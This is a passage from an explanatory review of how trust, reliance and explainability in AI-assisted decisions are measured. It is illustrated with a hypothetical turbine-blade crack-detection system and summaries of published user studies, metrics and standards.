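Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found that the questionnaire skews answers towards positive ratings even when it is used unchanged. The order of the items may contribute, because respondents read all five distrust items before the first item on trust. Porter and Fealing presented the TOAST items in random order, which prevents any one order from biasing everyone's answers in the same direction.

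If the skew is about the same each time, the workshop can still compare scores before and after a change to the heat maps. But it has less reason to treat 4, the midpoint of the scale, as the boundary between trust and distrust.

### Whether the questionnaires work for AI

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) assesses Jian and colleagues' questionnaire more favourably. In each of two studies, 270 people read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical app. The first study varied how well the AI performed, and the second varied its integrity, meaning how fairly it treated the user. Trust scores were much higher for the better version of every application.

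This research also found two factors but kept a single score, partly because alpha for all twelve items was 0.94. The calculation above shows that two distinct groups of items can produce an alpha nearly that high, so the high alpha is a weak reason for using a single score.

Filling in twelve items interrupts people's work, so the researchers also tested a three-item version covering confidence in the AI assistant, its reliability and whether the person can trust it. Its alpha was 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between items, so respondents were giving nearly the same answer three times. The short version is convenient for repeated use, but it could not show whether an inspector's doubts concern the model's accuracy or management's reasons for buying it.

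Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would use the application. Together with a few other factors, such as age and general trust in machines, the scores accounted for more than 70% of the variation in stated intentions. But participants answered the questions about trust and intentions in one sitting, and they had only read about the system. When Porter and Fealing had people make real choices, the final TOAST scores did not correlate with how much people relied on the system.

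Nobody in the video or description studies worked with an AI system. The results support using the questionnaire to compare first impressions of chatbots, cars and similar applications. They are weaker evidence about inspectors who have used one system every day for a year, or about AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

### Averages over different groups of people

Szajnfarber points out that developers, domain experts and end users trust a system for different reasons. They therefore also answer the same questionnaire item on different grounds. A programmer who calls the crack model reliable may be thinking of its error rate on test photographs, while an inspector may mean that it usually flags the blades they would have flagged. If the inspector and the model overlook the same kind of crack, their agreement will raise the inspector's rating even though both are wrong.

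End users may base their answers on very little experience. In research that SERC summarises, people's existing negative attitudes to autonomous vehicles could outweigh how useful they thought the vehicles were and made people less tolerant of minor errors. Szajnfarber adds that passengers want to have heard of no recent fiery crashes. News of an accident elsewhere could therefore lower an airline's trust in the blade system even if the system had not changed.

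An average over these groups can hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose ten developers, ten inspectors and ten airline employees fill in the same questionnaire twice. Between the two rounds, an engineer discovers the problem with glare, and an outside body certifies the system on the basis of older tests. The developers' average falls from 6 to 4, the airline employees' average rises from 4 to 6, and the inspectors' average stays at 5. The overall average is 5 both times, although the people who know the model best have lost confidence in it. The workshop should report each group separately.

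### Why one measurement is not enough

Trust changes as people gain experience. Porter and Fealing asked online participants to sort pictures of bullets from pictures of empty casings, with an automated helper that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. The 294 people in the analysis filled in TOAST before training, after a series of single decisions about whether to use the helper, and again after such decisions for groups of four pictures.

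Trust in both helpers fell significantly after the grouped decisions, although neither helper's accuracy had changed. Porter and Fealing had expected trust in the better helper to grow with use. The new way of working may have caused the fall, or participants may have become tired or more aware of the errors. A team that measured trust only once would have got a result that depended on when it asked.

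*Measures for explainable AI* notes that trust can collapse quickly after conspicuous errors or many false alarms, and is hard to rebuild. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* separates trust in a particular situation from general trust in automation. People's scores on its scale differed between videos that showed a near-failure and videos that didn't.

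The workshop could measure trust before training, after a few weeks of use, and after any serious error or new version of the model. It could use the three-item version for frequent checks and a longer questionnaire at the main points. It should also link each inspector's answers over time, because if the least trusting inspectors ask for other work, the average will rise even if nobody has changed their mind.

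### High scores and deserved trust

The experiments supporting these questionnaires show that scores change with differences in quality that people know about. Viewers saw the chatbot give absurd answers, and readers learned from the description that an application performed badly. In ordinary use, people may not see the most serious faults. For example, the blade system's inspectors examine the blades it flags, so they may never see the cracks it misses.

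Suppose one blade in 100 is cracked. A model that misses one crack in 20 lets through one cracked blade for every 2,000 inspected, and a model that misses one in five lets through one for every 500. If the two models produce similar flags and heat maps, inspectors have no reason to trust the worse model less.

Greater trust doesn't reliably indicate better understanding either. In Schuff and colleagues' study of a program that classified restaurant reviews, people who trusted the program more were, if anything, worse at predicting its output, after adjustment for other factors.

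The workshop also cannot convert a trust score into an error rate. An average score of 5.8 out of 7 does not show what share of cracks the inspectors think the model finds, so the workshop cannot compare their estimate with the true share to see whether they trust the model too much. It could instead ask them how many of 100 cracked blades they expect the model to flag. If they say 95 and tests show 80, they are overconfident. This can happen even if every item on the trust questionnaire is valid.

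## How is it measured whether people rely on the system when they should?

An inspector who trusts the crack model too much causes harm only when they accept a wrong verdict. Accepting a wrong verdict is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. Either can put a cracked blade back into an engine, because the inspector may pass a blade whose crack the model missed or override a correct flag.

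Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that reliance can differ from trust. A bank customer may follow advice from an adviser they distrust because it looks like the best option, or reject one recommendation from an adviser they generally trust.

### Warranted trust

People sometimes rely on a good system for bad reasons. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) therefore call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. In their account, a person trusts a system to keep a particular contract, such as "flags every crack over 2 mm", and the system is trustworthy if it can keep that contract.

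In one example, a company with a large budget builds both an accurate model and a polished screen. If users trust the model because of the screen, their trust is unwarranted, even though the model performs as they expect. This becomes dangerous when the company puts a worse model behind the same screen. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction, noting that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

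Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring trust, changing how good the model really is, and measuring trust again. The more trust changes in response, the more of it is warranted. The workshop could run this test on stored photographs by replacing the crack model, which misses one crack in 20, with a copy that misses one in five. If the inspectors' trust scores stayed the same, their trust would be unwarranted by this definition, even if they had no way to notice the missed cracks. The test does not measure whether trust is at the right level. Inspectors who always overestimated the model by the same amount could still pass.

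On this account, an explanation of a bad model, such as a heat map that reveals the glare on blade 47, should make people trust the model less. Jacovi and colleagues call this warranted distrust and count it as a success. They also argue that trust requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures nothing useful.

### Deciding twice

If an inspector sees a flag on blade 47 and sends the blade for repair, nobody can tell whether they followed the system or had spotted the crack themselves. Schemmer and colleagues solve this with a design from research on human advice, in which the person decides alone, sees the system's answer, and then decides again.

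Suppose inspectors do this for 200 photographs of blades whose true condition a laboratory has established. Before seeing the system's verdicts, they judge 150 blades correctly (75%). The system's verdicts are correct for 170 (85%).

| Inspector's first verdict | System's verdict | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

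Reliance is visible only in the 60 photographs where the inspector's first verdict differs from the system's. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the other 140. If the inspector's first verdict, the system's verdict and the final verdict are all the same, we can't tell whether the inspector relied on the system or on their own judgment.

Researchers have not agreed on names for the possible outcomes. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), when a person who was wrong accepts correct advice, the outcome is called "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in a third. Comparing rates of over-reliance from two studies therefore requires checking what each study counted.

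### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Three simpler measures are common:

- agreement rate = final decisions that match the system's / all final decisions
- switching rate = changes to the system's answer / cases where the first decision differed from it
- weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the inspectors switch to the system's verdict in 40 of the 60 disagreements and keep their own verdict whenever the system agrees with it. The switching rate is 40/60, or 67%, and the agreement rate is 180/200, or 90%. The agreement rate makes reliance look heavy, but 140 of the 180 matches existed before the inspectors saw the system's verdict.

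Weight of advice measures reliance when people make numerical estimates. If an inspector first judges a crack to be 2 mm long, the system gives 4 mm, and the inspector settles on 3.5 mm, the inspector has moved 1.5 mm of the 2 mm towards the advice, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the inspector ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. An average can also mislead, since 0.5 may mean that every inspector moved halfway to the advice or that half ignored the system and half copied it.

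None of these measures takes account of whether the system was right, so they cannot separate good reliance from bad.

### Two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues use one ratio for each kind of disagreement:

relative AI reliance = (times a person who was wrong followed correct advice) / (times a person was wrong and the advice was correct)

relative self-reliance = (times a person who was right resisted wrong advice) / (times a person was right and the advice was wrong)

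Both measures run from 0 to 1, and an ideal inspector would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach this, because some of a system's errors follow no pattern a person could learn to recognise.

The workshop runs its trial with two groups of inspectors, and only the second group sees a heat map with each verdict. To keep the arithmetic simple, both groups make the same first judgments.

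| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's errors corrected, out of 40 | 28 | 34 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Correct verdicts held, out of 20 | 8 | 5 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Right in the end, out of the 60 disagreements | 36 (60%) | 39 (65%) |
| Right in the end, out of all 200 | 166 (83%) | 169 (84.5%) |

Total accuracy rises with heat maps, but inspectors also accept more of the system's errors. If the workshop looked only at the last row, it would conclude that the heat maps help.

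The heat maps have not made inspectors any better at telling good advice from bad. Without them, inspectors switch to the system's verdict 70% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. With them, both figures rise by 15 points, to 85% and 75%, so the gap is still 10 points. Accuracy improves only because the trial contains 40 cases where the system is right and 20 where it is wrong. If those numbers were reversed, the same change in behaviour would gain 3 correct verdicts and lose 6.

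The value of the trade also depends on the kinds of error. If the six extra corrections spare sound blades from repair and the three extra mistakes are missed cracks, the heat maps do more harm than good when a missed crack is more than twice as bad as an unnecessary repair. The workshop would need more data in any case, because with so few disagreements neither change is statistically significant (p is about 0.11 for the first ratio and 0.31 for the second, if the cases are independent).

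Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard for appropriate reliance. The person and the system together must be more accurate than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Both groups of inspectors fail this standard because neither does better than the system alone, which gets 85% right.

### What explanations did when people and AI were equally good

Several early studies found that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people accept more advice would raise their accuracy. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with AI 74.6% and the AI alone 87.0%.

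Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, with about 100 people in each condition. Those who had the AI's help saw its answer from the start, so the evidence comes from comparing groups.

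On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw the AI's confidence, and 88% when the screen also highlighted the words behind its answer. Adding these explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on this task or the other two.

As in the blade trial, people's behaviour changed in a way that the overall figures don't show. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer lowered accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions but raised it by 5% on book reviews, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to people.

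Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

Confidence scores are an alternative to explanations and are easier to produce. Labarta and colleagues found that people shown confidence scores recognised 75% of an image network's correct answers and 64% of its mistakes, while people shown heat maps did not do well on both with any type of heat map.

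### A gain that may have had a cost

Schemmer and colleagues applied their ratios in an experiment with 200 people, who decided whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose 16 reviews, half of which it got wrong. One group also saw LIME highlights on the words that had influenced the AI.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
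| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Final accuracy | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The rise in the first ratio was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the fall in the second was not significant (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights reduced under-reliance without simply making people accept more advice. But the reported test result is consistent with a true change in self-reliance anywhere from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, so self-reliance may have fallen by as much as the first ratio rose.

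They also say that people without highlights could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. But these people gave up their own answer for 30% of the correct advice and 28% of the wrong advice, so they mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. With highlights, the figures were 39% and 31%, a modest improvement in a task where people were barely better than chance. Neither group achieved complementary performance.

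Trust scores were almost the same in both groups, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the change in reliance.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off. Relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only listed important features. But relative self-reliance was 1.0 to 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. This interval is wide, but every value in it means more over-reliance.

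### Making people think first

One theory is that people rarely study each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three methods of interrupting this habit, which they called cognitive forcing functions. Depending on the method, people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

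The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then chose a replacement. A simulated AI was right about three meals in four. The table shows how often people picked the correct ingredient.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals that the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

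When the AI was wrong, people with a plain explanation did far worse than people with no help. Cognitive forcing cut the share who accepted the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. This measure is broader than Schemmer and colleagues' because it includes people who would have been wrong anyway. In the blade trial without heat maps, inspectors end up agreeing with 22 of the system's 30 errors, which is 73% by Buçinca and colleagues' measure. Schemmer and colleagues' measure includes only the 20 errors where the inspectors' own verdict was correct, and inspectors give up that verdict in 12 of them (60%).

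Forcing did not improve accuracy across all meals. Based on the figures, people seem to have done slightly worse on the meals the AI got right, at about 67% with forcing instead of 72% without. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. On the full task, including the replacement, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

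Every group with AI received explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations caused the over-reliance. A group that saw suggestions without explanations might have done just as badly.

Asking people to decide before they see the system's verdict makes reliance measurable, but it is also one of the experiment's three forcing functions, so it may itself reduce over-reliance. The workshop's inspectors normally see a flag straight away, so in daily work they may accept more wrong verdicts than they did in the trial. The workshop could check this by adding a third group that sees the verdicts immediately and comparing its accuracy on the cases the system gets wrong with that of inspectors working alone.

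### The cost of checking

In some experiments, explanations have reduced over-reliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer unchecked.

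In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. With four exits, someone who guesses will match a wrong suggestion only 25% of the time, compared with 50% in a yes-or-no task, so guessing is less often mistaken for reliance on the AI.

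In the first study, with 340 people, highlighted paths made no difference to over-reliance in small mazes or in medium ones, where the researchers had expected an effect. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people with highlighted paths accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Following a path until it hits a wall is quicker than solving a maze of that size alone. In later studies, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, and it also fell when a correct answer earned more money.

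People can easily see when a path through a maze is wrong, but few explanations make errors that easy to spot. The original heat map for blade 47 looks the same whether or not the model used the crack, so the inspector still has to examine the blade to find out whether the verdict is right. This takes as much work as inspecting the blade without the AI, so the theory predicts that heat maps will do little to reduce over-reliance. A display that measured the supposed crack and showed it enlarged beside a sound edge might do more, because the inspector could reject a scratch at a glance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly concludes that explanations rarely help people perform better than the AI, and that their value depends on whether people can use them to verify the answer.

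Explanations that are easy to believe and hard to check can do the most harm. Labarta and colleagues describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which a model made bail decisions based on race and gender. The 41 participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when the explanations named more acceptable reasons, such as previous time in jail, although the model's decisions had not changed.

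### Language-model assistants

The AI in these experiments was a small classifier, an early language model or a simulation. Current assistants can write a fluent paragraph supporting any answer, and checking that paragraph takes longer than checking a highlighted word. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining their accuracy or logic. It proposes offering supporting explanations when a user's trust is low, because a person who doubts the advice is more likely to read the explanations critically.

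*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found small benefits from written explanations of AI advice based on several kinds of input. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points when the AI gave one combined verdict, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of input. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, which was not a significant difference. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect, because explanations had no measurably different effect on how often people followed advice whether it was right or wrong. People also overrode fewer errors when the advice was separated by input, so a more detailed answer can increase over-reliance.

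*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared what people said about their reliance with what they did. The correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. People who said they relied on the AI more also used its explanations more, while people who used the underlying evidence relied on the AI less. Evidence may make people more critical, or critical people may look for evidence. Because self-reports are only a rough guide, the workshop should record what inspectors do with each verdict.

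### Who is the better judge

Together, the experiments show no reliable benefit from explanations. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites an earlier meta-analysis that found no significant difference between people's performance with explained and unexplained AI advice. If explanations mainly make people accept more advice, their average effect should be near zero, because accepting more advice helps in experiments where the AI is usually right and hurts in those where it is often wrong.

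*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, addressed the broader question of whether people working with AI outperform the better of the two alone. On average, they did worse. Combinations tended to gain accuracy when people alone were better than the AI, and to lose it when the AI was better.

Whether the person or the machine is more accurate also affects what counts as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues cite a case in which a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 50%. If the machine's errors are random, the person should always follow it, and a tester who counts each accepted error as over-reliance penalises a sensible policy. A person can do better than always following a more accurate machine only if its errors follow a pattern the person can recognise.

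The blade system may have such a pattern, because the model misses cracks on dull blades. Suppose 15 of the 20 cases where the inspector was right and the system wrong involve dull blades, but only 5 of the 40 opposite cases do. Inspectors who kept their own verdict on dull blades and took the system's on shiny ones would be right in 15 + 35 = 50 of the 60 disagreements, compared to 39 with heat maps. Over all 200 photographs they would reach 90%, better than the system alone. A printed note about dull blades could therefore improve accuracy more than a heat map on every verdict, if inspectors remember it and the pattern holds on new photographs.

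## How are the measures combined when a system is tested?

After its tests, the workshop might know that 54 of 60 inspectors can predict the system's verdicts, that the system's heat maps have an infidelity of 0.8, that average trust is 5.8 out of 7, and that inspectors resist only a quarter of the system's wrong advice. A manager who has to approve the system would probably prefer one number. Some researchers have tried to provide one, while others argue for reporting the results side by side.

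### One score for an explanatory text

Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, propose a score called the Degree of Explainability, or DoX. They start from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory that explaining means answering questions with the intention of producing understanding. On this view, a text is more explainable if it answers more basic questions about whatever needs explaining. A program calculates the score in four steps:

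1. Someone lists the aspects that need explaining, such as "crack" and "glare".
2. The program combines each aspect with a fixed set of generic questions, such as what, why, how and when.
3. It splits the text into short statements, called details.
4. A language model rates how pertinent each detail is to each question. The program ignores near-duplicates and ratings below a threshold, which Sovrano and Vitali set at 0.15.

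If P(q, a) is the sum of the remaining ratings for question q about aspect a, then

average DoX = (1/|Q|) × Σ_q [(1/|A|) × Σ_a P(q, a)],

where |Q| is the number of questions and |A| the number of aspects. Suppose the supplier's guide to the crack model gets these ratings for two questions and two aspects:

| Question | Crack | Glare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
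| Why | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The average DoX is 0.45. The supplier then adds the sentence "The score is high because the model has found a crack", which is rated 0.6 for "why" and "crack". The average DoX rises to 0.60, although the sentence is false for blade 47. Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge that DoX does not measure whether the text is true, and say that testers should use it with metrics that do.

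Every new detail can add to the sum, so the score has no upper limit and no obvious pass mark. Sovrano and Vitali leave the choice of a threshold for legal compliance to future work.

DoX was tested on two systems, one that decides on loans and one that estimates the risk of heart disease. Removing the output of the explanation method lowered the average DoX from 1.52 to 0.46 for the loan system and from 1.49 to 0.53 for the heart system. A large fall was almost certain, because the list of aspects came from what the models and their explanation methods report. A different language model gave 0.86 and 0.23 for the loan system, so scores are comparable only if the same language model produced them.

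Sovrano and Vitali also compared DoX with quiz results from two earlier user studies, with 103 and 89 participants. Some participants had only the system's ordinary explanations, while others could also consult more than 50 web pages on the subject. The extra pages raised the average DoX from 1.19 to 18.75 for loans and from 0.21 to 21.59 for heart disease. Participants who had these pages did better in the quizzes (p between 0.0002 and 0.02).

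These comparisons cover only the quiz questions whose answers were not in the ordinary explanations. They show that people answer more questions correctly when the answers are available to them. A team choosing between two drafts of a guide would more likely see scores as close as 14 and 15, and the studies give no evidence about differences that small.

DoX also doesn't measure presentation. In the heart study, a document of more than 50 printed pages scored the same as an interactive tool built from the same material. Sovrano and Vitali therefore recommend DoX as a cheap check during development, not as a full replacement for user studies. The workshop could use it to find gaps in the guide, such as the zero for "why" and "glare". Someone would have to describe a heat map in words before DoX could score it.

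### A grade for each audience

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets separate levels from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, the general public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. It does not combine these levels into one score. For users, the low levels require material such as a manual. At higher levels, a user can ask the system why it has just done something, or what it would do in a hypothetical situation.

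The blade system might therefore reach a high level for inspectors and a low one for accident investigators if it gives a reason for every flag but does not record which version of the model was running. An average of the two levels would be misleading because a good display for inspectors does not help an investigator. The levels also show only an order, so the step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

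The levels describe what the system provides, so an engineer still needs a separate test of whether inspectors understand the answers.

### Two designs with the same average

Averages can mislead even with a single audience. Suppose the workshop compares two heat-map designs for its inspectors. Faithfulness is the share of photographs in which the heat map highlights what drove the score. Understanding is the share of cases in which an inspector correctly reads what the heat map indicates. Design A scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.4 for understanding, and design B scores 0.5 and 0.8, so both average 0.65.

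If understanding does not depend on whether the heat map is faithful, multiplication gives the share of cases with each result:

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector gets the true reason | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Inspector gets a false reason | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Inspector cannot read the heat map | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Design A mostly leaves inspectors without a reason, and they may then examine the blade themselves. Design B gives them a false reason ten times as often as design A does. Training or clearer labels might fix design A, but design B needs a different explanation method, because better training would lead inspectors to accept more of its false reasons.

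Weighting the average does not solve the problem. Design A wins if faithfulness gets more than half the weight, and design B wins if it gets less, so whoever sets the weights decides the result. When the measures have different scales, someone also has to decide how much infidelity equals one point on a trust questionnaire.

### Twelve properties in place of one

The alternative is a profile, which reports each property separately. Gipiškis and Kurasova cite a review by Nauta and colleagues that covers 29 quantitative evaluation methods and sorts them under 12 properties. Nauta and colleagues argue that explainability has many facets and that evaluators should measure several of them together. Their properties all begin with "co", and each suggests a question about the heat map for blade 47:

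| Property | Question for the workshop |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Does it highlight what drove the score? |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? |
| Consistency | Does the same model always produce the same heat map for this photograph? |
| Continuity | Does a nearly identical photograph get a similar heat map? |
| Contrastivity | Would a blade with no flag get a different one? |
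| Covariate complexity | Does it use simple features that people recognise? |
| Compactness | Is it small enough to take in? |
| Composition | Does the format suit the job? |
| Confidence | Does it show how certain the model is? |
| Context | Does it meet this inspector's needs? |
| Coherence | Does it fit what inspectors already know about cracks? |
| Controllability | Can the inspector adjust or question it? |

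Some properties can conflict. The original heat map for blade 47 scores well on coherence but badly on correctness, and the corrected one does the reverse. A single score would hide this difference, but the profile shows it, so the engineers know to check the lamp and the training photographs.

### A card for each measure

The quality of a profile depends on its measures, and their names do not reliably indicate what they measure. Gipiškis and Kurasova examined eleven surveys of explainability metrics, published between 2021 and 2025. One survey found close to a hundred metrics, some of which had the same name but were calculated differently. In others, different names referred to the same property. Authors also often failed to state which property a metric was meant to measure or under what conditions a result was valid.

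A proposed evaluation card has four sections. The first names the metric, the property it measures and the kind of evaluation, which can range from automatic proxies to tests with real users on real tasks. Stating the kind of evaluation should discourage people from drawing conclusions about users from a calculation that involved no users. The other sections cover the assumptions and context, the evidence that the metric works, and its relationship to similar metrics.

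One field on the card is for stating which property has priority when two metrics conflict. On the sample card for the deletion test, Gipiškis and Kurasova give deletion priority over insertion when a safety auditor has to identify the features a model needs to work. The workshop could similarly decide that correctness has priority over coherence for its engineers.

The template has no field for whether a high or a low value is better. A high deletion score is good on the sample card but bad in Picard and colleagues' version of the test. Without this field, a manager comparing results from two suppliers could pick the worse one.

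The cards are still a proposal. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest introducing them at workshops and adding them to the checklists that conferences already use, but they did not test whether the cards improve evaluations. They also say the cards cannot settle disagreements about which properties an explanation should have.

### Tiers of evidence

Sanchez and Yu grade the evidence for an interpretation method using TRUST, a framework of five tiers meant to require progressively stronger independent evidence. They graded four methods as robust, partial or unaddressed on each tier. iRF finds interactions between variables such as genes, GCT produces hypotheses about what activates regions of the brain, and CD-T and SPEX interpret language models.

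| Tier | Evidence required | iRF | GCT | CD-T | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model predicts well, and the interpretation is accurate and useful for the task | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 2 | Independent experts can review the results efficiently | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3 | Results are stable and mean the same to different specialists | Robust | Partial | Partial | Unaddressed |
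| 4 | The method works across many data sets and settings | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5 | People act on the result and new evidence confirms it | Robust | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed |

The highest tier a method reaches would be a poor summary of its results, as GCT shows. GCT is graded robust on tier 5 because researchers had a language model generate stories designed to activate particular brain regions and then measured whether they did. It is graded only partial on tier 1 because the language model that words the hypotheses may oversimplify or invent something. There can therefore be strong evidence that a method's predictions come true but weaker evidence that it describes the model accurately.

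The grades are not independent assessments, because Yu helped to develop all four methods and the framework grew out of work on iRF. The strongest result also comes from only five cases. In a study of heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and interactions that iRF suggested, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of about 28% to over 99%.

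Tier 5 would still be useful to the workshop. If the heat maps indicate that glare causes false flags, the engineers can predict that a diffuse lamp will reduce them, fit one, and count the flags on the next 1,000 blades. A lower count would support the explanation without relying on anyone's opinion of the heat maps.

### From a profile to a decision

The manager still has to accept or reject the system. One way to decide is to set a pass mark for each important property and require the system to reach every mark, so that a good result on one property cannot make up for a bad result on another. With a pass mark of 0.6 for both faithfulness and understanding, designs A and B would fail.

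Every added requirement makes it more likely that a good system will fail by chance. If a system has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has a 59% chance of passing all five (0.9⁵). Larger samples raise a good system's chance of passing each test but cost more, particularly when the tests need inspectors.

Choosing the important measures after seeing the results causes the opposite error. If an explanation has no real effect, and each of 12 independent measures has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an improvement, there is a 46% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95¹²). The supplier could then advertise that result. The workshop should therefore name its few decisive measures in the contract and use the rest to find causes. Missed cracks would be an obvious decisive measure, because the system is meant to find cracks.

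### Tests through the life of the system

ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), the draft of TS 6254, arranges its guidance by stages of a system's life. The stages run from inception through development, verification and validation, and deployment to monitoring, re-evaluation and retirement. For three of them, the draft separates work on the explainability component from explainability's contribution to the rest of the work. In the blade system, the heat-map software is the component, and the division might look like this:

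| Stage | Work on the heat maps | Use of the heat maps on the rest of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Check that they highlight a sticker planted in the training photographs | Look for patterns in the crack model's errors |
| Verification and validation | Test faithfulness, then run the acceptance test with inspectors | Decide which kinds of photograph need more testing |
| Deployment | Check that inspectors can read them on the workshop's own screens | Work out what lighting each site needs |

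The two columns can show opposite results. A heat map that correctly highlights the glare on blade 47 passes its own test but reveals a fault in the crack model. If the workshop recorded a single result for "explainability", the supplier might have an incentive to hide the glare, because a heat map over the crack would make the system look better.

The order of the tests also matters. An engineer who used the original heat map to look for faults would conclude that the crack model responds to cracks and stop looking. The workshop should therefore test the heat maps before using them to test anything else.

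Even then, the engineer should use another method to check what the heat maps suggest. Suppose the system has wrongly flagged 60 sound blades, and the heat maps highlight glare on 45 of them. The engineer photographs those 45 blades again under a diffuse lamp, and 40 of the flags disappear. This evidence that the lighting caused most of these flags comes from comparing the system's verdicts directly, so it holds even if some of the heat maps were wrong.

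The workshop also needs to plan the work before and after these three stages. At inception, it decides who needs an explanation and writes the requirements. Once the system is in use, it can record how often inspectors override flags and how often the heat maps highlight the edge of the blade, where glare usually appears. A sudden change in either could mean that someone has moved a lamp. After the system is retired, an accident investigator may still need the old model and photographs to work out why it passed a particular blade.

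Erin Lanus of Virginia Tech has proposed running tests once, periodically or continuously, depending on how often a model is updated or learns in use, according to the report of a September 2025 workshop on AI and systems engineering (SERC, 2025). The blade workshop could repeat its automatic faithfulness tests for every new version and its tests with 60 inspectors less often. But a new version can confuse inspectors even if its faithfulness hasn't changed, so the automatic tests cannot fully replace the tests with inspectors.

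### A checklist for defence programmes

*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes a trustworthiness metric for the United States Department of Defense. Pomales and Charnetzki work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. Their metric assesses the choices a team makes during development, so that testers know early which tests the finished system will need.

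Pomales and Charnetzki describe one part of their approach in detail, a checklist of 14 items about a programme's requirements. The test lead completes it with the programme manager and other experts. One item is to prioritise developing interpretable and explainable models. Others include involving end users, identifying biases, logging the system's activity, and giving users a way to report errors.

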